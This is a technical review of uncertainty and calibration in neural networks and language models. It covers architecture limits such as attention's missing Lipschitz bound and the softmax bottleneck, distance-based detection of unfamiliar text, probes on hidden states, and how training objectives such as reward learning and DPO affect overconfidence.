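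Layer normalisation also limits the growth of vectors inside the network. BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers, and most transformers apply this operation many times. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This turns (1, 2, 3) and (50, 100, 150) into the same vector, about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). An unusually large internal vector therefore doesn't lead to unusually large logits if the network normalises it first.

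Layer normalisation removes the mechanism in the ReLU proof by limiting the logits, but confidence on unfamiliar text can still be close to 1. A normalised vector of 768 numbers, the size used in the smaller BERT, has a length of √768, or about 27.7, before any learned rescaling. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their logits can be as large as 27.7. A gap that large puts the confidence within one part in a trillion of 1.

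Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, breaks the proof in another way. Each position receives a weighted average of vectors from other positions, and the weights depend on the input, so the network doesn't reduce to one fixed matrix in each region. Ulmer writes in his thesis that the argument is harder to make for components such as attention, and that scaling one feature doesn't apply to a sequence of token vectors. He turns to experiments instead. Ulmer and Cinà also leave open whether the proof extends to discrete features or to the GELU, which BERT uses as a smooth alternative to the ReLU. The GELU behaves like a ReLU for large inputs, so extending the proof to it seems easier than extending it to discrete features.

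### Attention can be arbitrarily sensitive

The main theoretical result about attention concerns sensitivity. A function f is Lipschitz continuous if some constant K satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

If a function has a Lipschitz constant K, moving its input by a distance of 1 can move its output by at most K. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no such constant when inputs can be arbitrarily large.

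In dot-product self-attention, the rate at which the output changes with the input grows with the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit. For example, in a sequence of three one-number tokens, 0, 10 and −10, each token's weight in the first token's output is proportional to the exponential of its product with the first token. Because the first token is 0, all the products are 0, the weights are equal, and the output is the average, 0. Raising the first token from 0 to 0.1 changes the products to 0.01, 1 and −1. The token with value 10 now gets most of the weight, and the output rises to about 5.8. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, the same change of 0.1 raises the output to almost 100.

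In practice the inputs are bounded, so attention does have a Lipschitz constant. However, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the known bounds grow with the length of the sequence and the size of its vectors. *How Smooth Is Attention?* adds that attention's local constant is hard to estimate because its tight value is unknown, unlike that of a linear layer or a standard activation function. Even for ordinary feed-forward networks, the bounds appear much larger than the true constants. A very large bound is therefore weak evidence that a trained model's output changes sharply when an ordinary sentence changes slightly.

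The lack of a global Lipschitz bound doesn't explain overconfidence either. A classifier whose logit gap is 2x becomes almost certain far from its data, even though the gap has a Lipschitz constant of 2. A function without a Lipschitz constant can still return moderate probabilities everywhere. The two results also describe opposite behaviour, since a ReLU classifier's probabilities barely change far from the data, while attention's output can change a great deal after a small edit to the input.

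Kim and colleagues also constructed a Lipschitz version of attention. It computes the weights from the squared distance between vectors instead of their dot product, and uses the same matrix to produce both vectors in each comparison. Its Lipschitz bound still grows with sequence length. They designed it for invertible networks, not to improve uncertainty estimates. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) states that transformers with proven Lipschitz bounds still hadn't solved the overconfidence problem.

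### What the output layer can represent

A language model's output layer restricts which probabilities it can assign. The network summarises the context in a vector h of d numbers and multiplies it by a learned vector w_v for each token v:

log p(v | context) = w_v · h − log Z

A language model's log-probabilities for the next token can be arranged in a table with one row for each context and one column for each token. Every row is a combination of the same d + 1 rows, however many contexts there are, where d is the length of the token vectors and the extra row accounts for making the probabilities sum to 1. With 100,000 tokens and vectors of 4,000 numbers, any fixed set of token vectors rules out most distributions over the vocabulary. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

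The restriction can matter even for four tokens. Language models often give related words a regular arrangement, so suppose that the vectors satisfy w_Paris − w_France = w_Rome − w_Italy. Subtracting the logits then gives

p(Paris) · p(Italy) = p(Rome) · p(France).

If a context allows only "Paris" and "Italy", each half the time, the model can't represent that distribution, because raising both words' probabilities also raises the product of the other two words' probabilities. Expected loss is lowest when all four words get a probability of 0.25. That prediction has an entropy of 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for the true distribution. The model is underconfident and puts half of its probability on words that never occur in this context.

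The softmax bottleneck is therefore a poor explanation for confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Broad uncertainty doesn't require a complicated distribution, because if the output vector h is short, all the logits are close to zero and all tokens have similar probabilities. Layer normalisation just before the output layer can prevent h from being short, but that restriction is separate from the bottleneck. A classifier with two labels and a vector of 768 numbers can represent any probabilities it needs. The bottleneck is more relevant to open-ended text, where the model has to distribute probability over particular sets of valid words. Training models that differ only in the width of the output vector would show how much the bottleneck affects calibration there.

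### Designs that measure distance

If confidence should fall as inputs become less familiar, one can build distance into the network. Hein and colleagues prove that this works for radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that decay with the squared distance from each training example:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl · exp(−γ ‖x − x_l‖²)

The weights α_kl can differ between classes, and γ sets how fast the terms decay. Far from all the training examples, every logit is close to zero, so the probabilities are nearly equal. In the theorem, α is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With two classes, γ = 1 and α = 10, an input at least 2.16 from the nearest training example is guaranteed to have both probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55. The choice of architecture can therefore prevent confident predictions far from the training data in the input space, but these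 networks rely on distances between raw inputs, which are of little use for text.

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Jeremiah Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, has an output layer that approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases its predictions on similarity to training examples and becomes more uncertain further away from them. The output layer compares inputs using features learned by the earlier layers, so it helps only if those layers keep unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones. SNGP therefore uses spectral normalisation, which limits how far a weight matrix can stretch a vector.

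To see how this protects distances, consider a layer that adds a function f to its input, g(x) = x + f(x). If f has a Lipschitz constant c below 1, then

(1 − c) · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c) · ‖x − x′‖.

With c = 0.5, two inputs 10 apart remain between 5 and 15 apart. The upper limit keeps similar inputs together, and the lower one keeps different inputs from merging. The guarantee weakens over many layers. After twelve such layers, the lower limit is 10 × 0.5¹², or about 0.002, although typical distances may shrink far less. In a transformer, normalising the weight matrices doesn't even ensure that c is below 1, because attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

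*Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* reports that single-network methods based on spectral normalisation estimate uncertainty well, but that using spectral normalisation inside attention slows training drastically. The paper proposes a distance-based form of attention, scaled by a theoretical Lipschitz bound, with an optional Gaussian process output layer.

Ulmer had serious difficulties with SNGP on text. He fine-tuned versions of BERT to recognise names in Danish news and to label parts of speech in Finnish, with five runs per model. The unfamiliar texts were Danish tweets and a mixture of Finnish hospital records, forum posts, tweets and poetry. The table compares SNGP with BERT using dropout sampling and with deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the network's internal vectors. Accuracy and F1 are measured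 on familiar text, and AUROC measures how well the best of several uncertainty scores separates unfamiliar text from familiar text.

| Model | Danish: accuracy | F1 | AUROC | Finnish: accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with dropout | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| BERT with DDU | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| BERT with SNGP | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

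SNGP failed to learn either task. Its Danish accuracy varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Its Danish predictions were close to uniform, with an average of 18.8 labels needed to cover 95% of the probability, compared with 2.3 for BERT with dropout. Ulmer left SNGP out of the English results, where some models had convergence problems.

Although SNGP was useless for recognising Danish names, it separated tweets from news as well as the other two models did. The unfamiliar Danish set had only 109 texts, and choosing the best uncertainty score after seeing the results makes every model look better. The comparison is better controlled than most because, within each language, the three models share the same pre-trained BERT and fine-tuning data. It shows that SNGP was hard to train in this setup, but not how well it would work if trained successfully. DDU learned both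 tasks but detected unfamiliar text no better than dropout.

### Comparisons between architectures

The best-known evidence that calibration differs between architectures comes from image models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found in 2021 that recent image models without convolutions (layers that apply the same small filter across an image) were among the best calibrated. Some of these were transformers, so the transformer architecture doesn't inherently produce poor calibration. Neither model size nor the amount of pre-training fully explained the differences, which the paper took as evidence that architecture matters. This is reasonable, but the model families were also trained differently, and comparing finished models can't rule out that training caused part of the difference. The result also may not hold for text.

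Comparisons on text are even more confounded. Ulmer's experiments also include LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, but he trained them from scratch, while the BERTs were pre-trained. Any differences could therefore come from the training data as easily as from the architecture.

Unlike ordinary language models, diffusion language models start with a sequence of masked positions, predict many tokens in parallel and fill in the answer over several steps. Within a block of text, they don't produce a left-to-right sequence of predictions whose probabilities one could multiply. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) tested uncertainty scores on four such models and eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and translation. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio (PRR)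 for one of the models, LLaDA-1.5, calculated up to a 50% rejection rate.

| Score | German–English translation | TriviaQA | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Perplexity | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Token probabilities when filled in | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
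| Changes in meaning during generation | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The scores designed for left-to-right generation did little better than random rejection on average. Agreement between sampled answers did best in the table, but the last two scores need only one answer instead of several. The first averages the log-probability of each token at the step when the model fills it in, and the second compares the meaning of the intermediate versions with that of the final answer. A method that combines both kinds of information came close to the best sampling methods and added about a hundredth as much running time as they did.

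Perplexity and the fill-in score both average token log-probabilities from the same trained network, so training data, model size and architecture can't explain the gap between their PRRs of 0.09 and 0.33. The network contains useful information, but perplexity has a low PRR because it doesn't fit the generation process. An architecture can therefore look bad at estimating uncertainty because researchers used a score designed for a different architecture.

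Vazhentsev and colleagues didn't test a matching left-to-right model, so their results can't show whether diffusion makes uncertainty more or less reliable. Their tests also concern wrong answers on standard benchmarks, not whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar text. Answering both questions would require training a diffusion model and a left-to-right model of the same size on the same text, choosing a suitable uncertainty score for each, and comparing them on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

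## Do learned representations lose the information that uncertainty needs?

A score based on distance from the training data works only if the network gives familiar and unfamiliar texts different internal vectors. Training a classifier doesn't guarantee this, because the loss depends only on the label probabilities. The network can discard anything about a text that doesn't help separate the classes. In feature collapse, it discards so much that an unrelated text gets the same vector as a familiar one.

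Suppose a sentiment classifier summarises each text in two numbers, one for how positive the wording is and one for how much legal language it contains. A lukewarm film review gets (0, 0) and a rental contract gets (0, 5). Legal language is useless for predicting sentiment, so training may push the second number towards zero until the contract also gets (0, 0). Any score computed from these numbers will then be the same for both texts, so recalibrating the output or adding a detector on top wouldn't help distinguish them.

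The loss allows collapse but doesn't require it. The output layer can give the second number a weight of zero, so legal language has no effect on the predictions even though the vector still records it. Some designs, such as SNGP, are meant to prevent collapse, but only experiments can show whether ordinary fine-tuning causes it.

### Distance and density scores

Many of these experiments use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text's vector lies from the nearest class of training examples:

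M(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here h(x) is the vector, μ_c is the average vector of class c, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much familiar vectors vary in each direction. A large value indicates an unfamiliar text.

Dividing by the variance means that a small difference can produce a large distance in a direction where familiar texts hardly vary. Suppose the two numbers in the sentiment example are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 for sentiment and 0.1 for legal language. A review that lies 2 units from its class average in sentiment has a distance of (2 / 2)² = 1. A contract 0.5 units away in legal language has a distance of (0.5 / 0.1)² = 25. If fine-tuning shrank the second number tenfold for every text, the 0.5 and the 0.1 would shrink by the same factor, so the distance would still be 25. In principle, this score can detect a feature even after it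 has become very small, although noise may obscure it sooner.

Density scores estimate how common vectors like h(x) are among the training examples. A Gaussian mixture gives each class its own average and covariance:

p(h) = Σ_c π_c · N(h; μ_c, Σ_c)

N is the Gaussian density and π_c is the weight of class c. With a single Gaussian, −log p(h) is half the Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the two scores rank texts identically. Nearest-neighbour scores measure the distance from h(x) to its k-th closest training vector, without assuming a Gaussian shape.

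### Detection before and after fine-tuning

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) compared these scores on the smaller RoBERTa encoder before and after fine-tuning. The pre-trained version, which never learned the classification task, only supplied vectors for the familiar texts, and they computed the averages and covariance from those vectors. They fine-tuned the other versions for ten epochs (passes through the training data). The table shows Mahalanobis distance results for the pre-trained encoder and the version fine-tuned on the standard classification loss. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar texts that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

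| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, pre-trained | AUROC, fine-tuned | Missed, pre-trained | Missed, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Inference (RTE) | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0% | 28.5% |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.990 | 0.961 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| News, some classes | News, other classes | 0.550 | 0.877 | 93.9% | 46.7% |

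Fine-tuning made unfamiliar texts harder to detect whenever they came from another dataset. Uppaal and colleagues also found that detection declined as fine-tuning went on, while accuracy on the familiar task rose. This is good evidence that fine-tuning caused the decline, because the architecture and test data stayed the same. They suggest stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise between detection and accuracy.

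The results don't support the stronger claim that fine-tuning destroys the information. On the seven comparisons with newsgroup posts, the fine-tuned encoder still reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.981, which would be impossible if most unfamiliar texts had the same vectors as familiar ones. The paper's explanation is that a pre-trained encoder places texts from one domain in a single cluster, and fine-tuning divides this cluster by class. Unfamiliar texts then end up between the class clusters, where distance scores detect them less reliably.

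The near-perfect scores before fine-tuning may partly reflect differences in format between the datasets. Newsgroup posts look quite unlike single sentences or image captions. IMDB and SST-2 both contain film reviews, but IMDB has whole reviews and SST-2 has short excerpts, so a detector could separate them by length alone. Comparing texts of the same length and format would show how much of the advantage depends on such cues.

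### Why the kind of shift matters

The last row of the table shows the opposite result. When the unfamiliar texts were news items from new classes, the pre-trained encoder's AUROC was 0.550, barely better than chance, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.877. The difference fits the distinction between background and semantic shift, although most of the cross-dataset pairs involve new classes as well as a new domain. Pre-trained vectors strongly reflect domain and style, so they work well when those change. If all the texts are news items, detection depends on distinctions between topics, and training on some of the classes may strengthen features that also separate the others.

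However, the pre-trained vectors did contain information about the new classes. The nearest-neighbour score computed from the same vectors had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.925 after fine-tuning. The Mahalanobis distance evidently missed much of this information. The exact size of the advantage from fine-tuning is less certain, because the paper reports identical values on all eight measures for two different training objectives, which may be a copying error.

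A system could detect new domains with the pre-trained encoder and classify texts with the fine-tuned one, but it would have to run two networks.

Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy on unfamiliar inputs without erasing their features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared training a whole network with training only a new output layer on ten image datasets with distribution shifts. Full fine-tuning was 2 percentage points more accurate on familiar data but 7 points less accurate on unfamiliar data. The paper's explanation is that the new output layer starts with random weights, so early updates change the features of familiar inputs to suit it, while features not present in the training inputs change little. The output layer then fits the altered features but not the rest. Training the output layer first and then the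 whole network was 10 points more accurate on unfamiliar data than full fine-tuning alone.

That study measured accuracy on images, so it doesn't establish that the same distortion makes text models overconfident. It does show that "lost" can mean either that a network no longer represents a feature or that it represents the feature in a way its output layer can't use.

### Distance scores for generated text

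Translation gives a network less reason to discard the subject of its input than sentiment classification does, because the output has to preserve the meaning. Distance scores might therefore work well even after fine-tuning. Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, tested this on translation, summarisation and question answering. With no classes to separate, they fitted one Gaussian to the training inputs:

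U(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

For the version in the table, h(x) is the average of the encoder's vectors for the input's tokens. The encoder is the part of the network that reads the input. The other scores use the probability of the generated text and the total uncertainty of an ensemble of five networks. All figures are AUROCs for separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

| Task and training data | Unfamiliar input | Distance | Output probability | Ensemble |
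|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | Scrambled sentences | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| English–German translation | French | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| English–German translation | Reddit | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| English–Russian translation | French | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| English–Russian translation | Reddit | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Summaries of film reviews | News | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
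| Summaries of news | Film reviews | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

A network can contain information that its output probabilities don't reflect, as happened when the English–German system received French inputs. The system often copied French sentences into its output and gave the copies a high probability. For one sentence that it copied unchanged, the uncertainty based on its output probability was only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance score was 0.97, because the encoder's vector for the sentence was clearly different from those for English text.

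Distance scores worked less well for the English–Russian system. On French inputs, their AUROC was 0.14 lower than that of output probability, though Vazhentsev and colleagues call the disadvantage slight. The Russian and German systems differ in both target language and amount of training text (62 million and 5.9 million sentence pairs, respectively), so comparing them doesn't show why distance scores did worse for Russian.

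Distance scores also depend heavily on how researchers summarise the vectors. On audiobook transcripts, averaging the English–Russian system's token vectors from the last encoder layer gave an AUROC of 0.86, while averaging across all layers and taking the maximum over the tokens gave 0.13. Both results came from the same network, so a poor result from a distance score is weak evidence that the network lost the relevant information.

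The distance score has a clearer advantage in speed. In one translation test, it took about 152 seconds, compared with 9,533 for the ensemble. Still, Gaussian mixtures did no better than dropout in Ulmer's Danish and Finnish experiments.

### Information in hidden states and in outputs

A language model's hidden state is the internal vector it holds for a token at a given layer. Liang and colleagues arrange four places to look for uncertainty in the order in which the model computes them:

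component updates → hidden states → token probabilities → meanings

The component updates are the vectors that attention and other parts of the network add to the hidden state. Each stage is computed from the one before, so it can't contain more information about the input and may contain less. For example, doubling the length of the hidden state vector doesn't change the token probabilities, because normalisation removes the difference. The last step, grouping answers by meaning, discards their wording. It requires the probabilities of whole answers, not just of the next token.

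This ordering limits the information available at each stage, but it doesn't determine how much of that information a particular score can capture. To measure that, Liang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct. The table shows their AUROCs for two versions of Qwen2.5 7B and an instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B. PopQA contains questions about entities that range from famous to obscure.

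| Information added | TriviaQA: Qwen chat | Qwen base | Llama chat | PopQA: Qwen chat | Qwen base | Llama chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component updates | 0.910 | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.921 | 0.913 |
| Hidden states | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.912 | 0.907 |
| Token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.899 |
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.909 | 0.893 |

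Each probe received the features named in its row and those in all the rows below it, so the probe that scored 0.908 used token probabilities and the meanings of 20 sampled answers as well as hidden states. With nested features, AUROC should mostly rise towards the top of the table even if the added information is slight, though it doesn't always, since extra features can make a probe harder to train.

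Adding hidden states to the other features raised AUROC by 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.036 on PopQA for the Qwen chat model, but by only 0.004 to 0.008 for the other two models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the gains were close to zero. The output therefore already contained most of the information about correctness that these probes could extract, although hidden states helped most with errors that the Qwen chat model made confidently.

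Another test checked whether directions in the representation that barely affect the output contain extra information about correctness. A probe on those directions alone predicted correctness well, but adding them to the directions that strongly affect the output made almost no difference to the prediction, because both sets contained the same information.

The two Qwen versions also give some evidence on post-training in larger models. The probe with hidden states reached a higher AUROC for the chat model than for the base model on both datasets, so these results show no loss of information about correctness. Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction training may change how this information is spread through the hidden state. The comparison isn't exact, because the two versions make different mistakes, and it doesn't test unfamiliar inputs. Uppaal and colleagues' experiment would still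 need to be repeated on large language models.

Existing uncertainty scores did no better than the corresponding probe and often did worse. A weak score can therefore fail to use information in the output probabilities.

### Reading doubt from a hidden state

Braun and colleagues extract uncertainty from hidden states without training on correct and incorrect answers. Their method uses the directions in which a hidden state would have to move to make words of doubt more likely:

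1. Collect words that express uncertainty, such as "unclear" and "contradictory", and words that express certainty, such as "conclusive".
2. Translate each word into a direction at a layer two thirds of the way through the network, using the average effect of changes at that layer on the final one.
3. Subtract the average certainty direction from the average uncertainty direction in each of four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.
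4. Measure how closely the hidden state matches these directions at the end of the model's reasoning, and multiply the result by the average entropy of the reasoning tokens.

The last step combines signs of doubt in the hidden state with the spread of the token probabilities. The next table shows AUROCs for predicting wrong answers, averaged over four benchmarks of mathematics, academic questions and trivia. The comparisons are between answers of similar length.

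| Model | Token entropy | Hidden-state match | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.689 | 0.667 | 0.710 |
| Magistral 1.1 | 0.626 | 0.676 | 0.683 |

With length controlled for, the combination of average entropy and the hidden-state match scored better than either alone for all three models. The hidden states therefore add information to average entropy, but they may not add any to the full token probabilities, since a better summary of those probabilities might do as well as the combination. Without the length control, the combination scored worse than the hidden-state match alone for Magistral (AUROC 0.657 versus 0.685).

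When Braun and colleagues translated the hidden states at the end of the reasoning into vocabulary, one of their uncertainty words appeared among the 15 highest-ranked tokens in at most 0.1% of cases. The hidden states did contain a signal of uncertainty, but it was too weak for these words to outrank the top tokens.

Hidden states can also contain information about why a question is uncertain. In one pair of prompts, a morning van holds 40 crates and an evening van holds 64. One prompt has the model work out how many crates are in "it" at three quarters of capacity, while the other specifies "the morning van". Braun and colleagues averaged the differences between Qwen3.5's hidden states over twelve such pairs and mapped the result to vocabulary tokens. "Ambiguous" ranked second among 248,320 tokens, although none of the prompts contained words like it. Twelve pairs are a small sample, but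 a single entropy score would miss this information.

### How far probes transfer

A probe that predicts a model's errors on one dataset may have learned little about errors in general. If most of the model's mistakes on a quiz are about sport, the probe can do well by recognising sports questions. Its scores would then be misleading on another dataset where the model answers sports questions well but chemistry questions poorly.

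Braun and colleagues tested how well probes transfer between benchmarks. They fitted each probe to 256 answers from one benchmark, used another 256 to choose its settings, and tested it on the other three benchmarks. On those three, the average AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.810 to 0.649 for Gemma, from 0.792 to 0.659 for Qwen and from 0.754 to 0.616 for Magistral. Small neural networks also transferred badly. Two of them, trained on Gemma's answers to TriviaQA, scored 0.50 on every other benchmark.

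A simpler probe, which uses only the difference between the average hidden states for wrong and right answers, transferred better. Its AUROC fell by only 1.4 to 4.1 percentage points, to 0.731, 0.687 and 0.686. More flexible probes probably fitted features specific to their benchmark, while the averages captured features shared more widely. This supports the view that hidden states contain some general information about errors, but much less than a probe's scores on its own benchmark suggest.

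### Why a successful probe isn't enough

A probe is a separate model trained for its own task, so even one that transfers well shows only that it can recover the information, not that the original model uses it. In the sentiment example, a probe could recover the amount of legal language perfectly from the second number, although the output layer gives that number a weight of zero. Changing the number from 0 to 5 would change the probe's output but not the classifier's.

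Testing whether a model uses the information requires changing the hidden state and observing the output. Braun and colleagues did this by adding one of their uncertainty directions u:

h′ = h + λ · ‖h‖ · u

The number λ sets the size of the change relative to the length of the hidden state. In examples with Qwen3.5, adding the directions made the model's answers more hesitant and less confident, even on simple questions. The intervention is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it changes the hidden state without changing the question.

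Still, the researchers chose these directions for their effect on words of doubt, so it isn't surprising that adding them makes the model sound doubtful. The result shows that the directions can influence the output, but the model may not normally rely on them when it is unsure. A more demanding test would remove the directions on questions that the model usually answers with justified doubt, and measure whether its confidence rises more than it does after removing random directions of the same size.

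## How does the training objective change calibration?

Even if a network's hidden states contain good information about its errors, its confidence may not reflect that information, because training may reward the network for ignoring it. Suppose a model has learned all it can about a group of questions. For each question it has two candidate answers, A and B. A is right 70% of the time and B is right the other 30%. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average cross-entropy loss in bits is

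−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.88 bits. At q = 0.99 it is 2.00 bits, because the penalty is very large whenever B is right. Now suppose that training samples an answer from the model and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

Suppose answer A is correct 70% of the time and a model chooses it with probability q. If training rewards correct answers, the expected reward keeps rising until q = 1, where the model's confidence in A exceeds its accuracy by 0.3. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. The reward for correct answers lacks this property, so *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that training on it will produce overconfident models.

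In practice, training often leaves a model less than completely certain. Many post-training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, multiplied by a weight β. If the model above starts at q = 0.7, the best trade-off is q = 0.78 with β = 1 and q = 0.99 with β = 0.1.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause overconfidence. *Narrow Decision Models* describes an alternative reward, which is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one, minus the probability the model gave to the sampled answer. In the example, if q is the model's probability for A, then A earns 0.7 − q on average and B earns q − 0.7, so both average zero when q is 0.7. On average, this reward moves the model in the direction that reduces the squared difference between confidence and outcome. This is the Brier score, which is also a proper loss.

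### From tokens to meanings

Base models learn to predict tokens, so it isn't obvious that their confidence in the meaning of a whole answer should be calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose why it might be. They measure semantic confidence, the share of sampled answers that express the most common meaning. If 35 of 50 answers mean Paris, the semantic confidence is 0.7. If a model is calibrated in this sense, the most common meaning is right for 70% of the questions with a semantic confidence of 0.7.

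Suppose a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence, the total probability of answers with the leading meaning, is 0.7. Multiplying the probability of each answer with that meaning by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, would lower the confidence to 0.6 and the average loss by about 0.03 bits per question. A base model trained to minimise loss should already have learned such an easy improvement.

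The argument has three steps, and only one has a full proof:

1. **Proved:** a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind reduces its loss.
2. **Assumed:** pre-training leaves no loss reduction that the model could easily have learned. An earlier theorem by Błasiok and colleagues supports a weaker version of this.
3. **Partly proved:** the adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict which meanings its own answers will have. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small extra circuit could compute the adjustment from such predictions, but not that training would find it.

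The last step matters because a language model has to make the adjustment one token at a time. In the example, answers that begin with "Paris" always have the leading meaning, so the probability of "Paris" as a first token is multiplied by 0.64. Answers that begin with "Rome" never do, so the factor for "Rome" is 1. If answers that begin with "The" mean Paris 70% of the time, the factor for "The" is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.64, or about 0.75. To compute this factor, the model has to be able to predict its own final answer, but it doesn't need access to the right one.

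The theory predicts that a base model will be calibrated when it can forecast the distribution of its answers before it writes the first token. It makes no such prediction for models trained on rewards or preferences, or for models that reason at length before answering. It also covers only confidence in the most probable meaning among the model's answers, not the probabilities of the other meanings.

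Image and text classifiers also train on cross-entropy, yet Guo and colleagues found some of them badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to when training stops. Developers of language models stop before the loss on held-out data rises, while developers of classifiers care mainly about accuracy and often continue past that point. A proper loss can't ensure calibration on new data if the model has overfitted its training data.

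### Testing the prediction

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). For each question, they sampled 50 answers and grouped them by meaning, as in semantic entropy. They prompted the models for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics, a chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer). They measured calibration with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE).

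Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that calibration worsens during preference training. The first version was the base model, and the second added supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, using cross-entropy. The third had the same fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. All three share a base model, so architecture and pre-training data can't explain the difference. But DPO also introduced new training examples, so the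 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

### When the model reasons first

Chain-of-thought prompts disrupted calibration in mathematics even for base models, as the theory allows. The base models became underconfident. For example, suppose 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 20 make various mistakes. The most common answer is right, but its semantic confidence is only 0.6. If this happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100% while confidence is far lower. Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

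Whether the model is underconfident depends on how one measures accuracy. The majority answer from many samples has a higher chance of being right than its share of the votes. A single sample in this example has a 0.6 chance of being right, the same as the semantic confidence.

To test the proposed cause, Nakkiran and colleagues measured how easily models could predict their own answers. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, to directly output the original model's distribution of final answers. They did this for each combination of five Qwen2.5 sizes and three response styles on GSM8K. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated.

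This fits the theory, but 15 results are few, and they aren't independent. Answers were both hard to predict and badly calibrated only with chain-of-thought prompts and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between reasoning and answering directly. Another property of long reasoning, such as accumulated mistakes, could produce the same pattern. The smallest model is more informative because its answers were hard to predict and badly calibrated even without a chain of thought, but it is a single case.

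### Which stage of post-training does the damage?

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. It also tests the tuned versions with and without the chat template, the format that marks text as coming from the user or the assistant.

| Version | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
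|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruction-tuned, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

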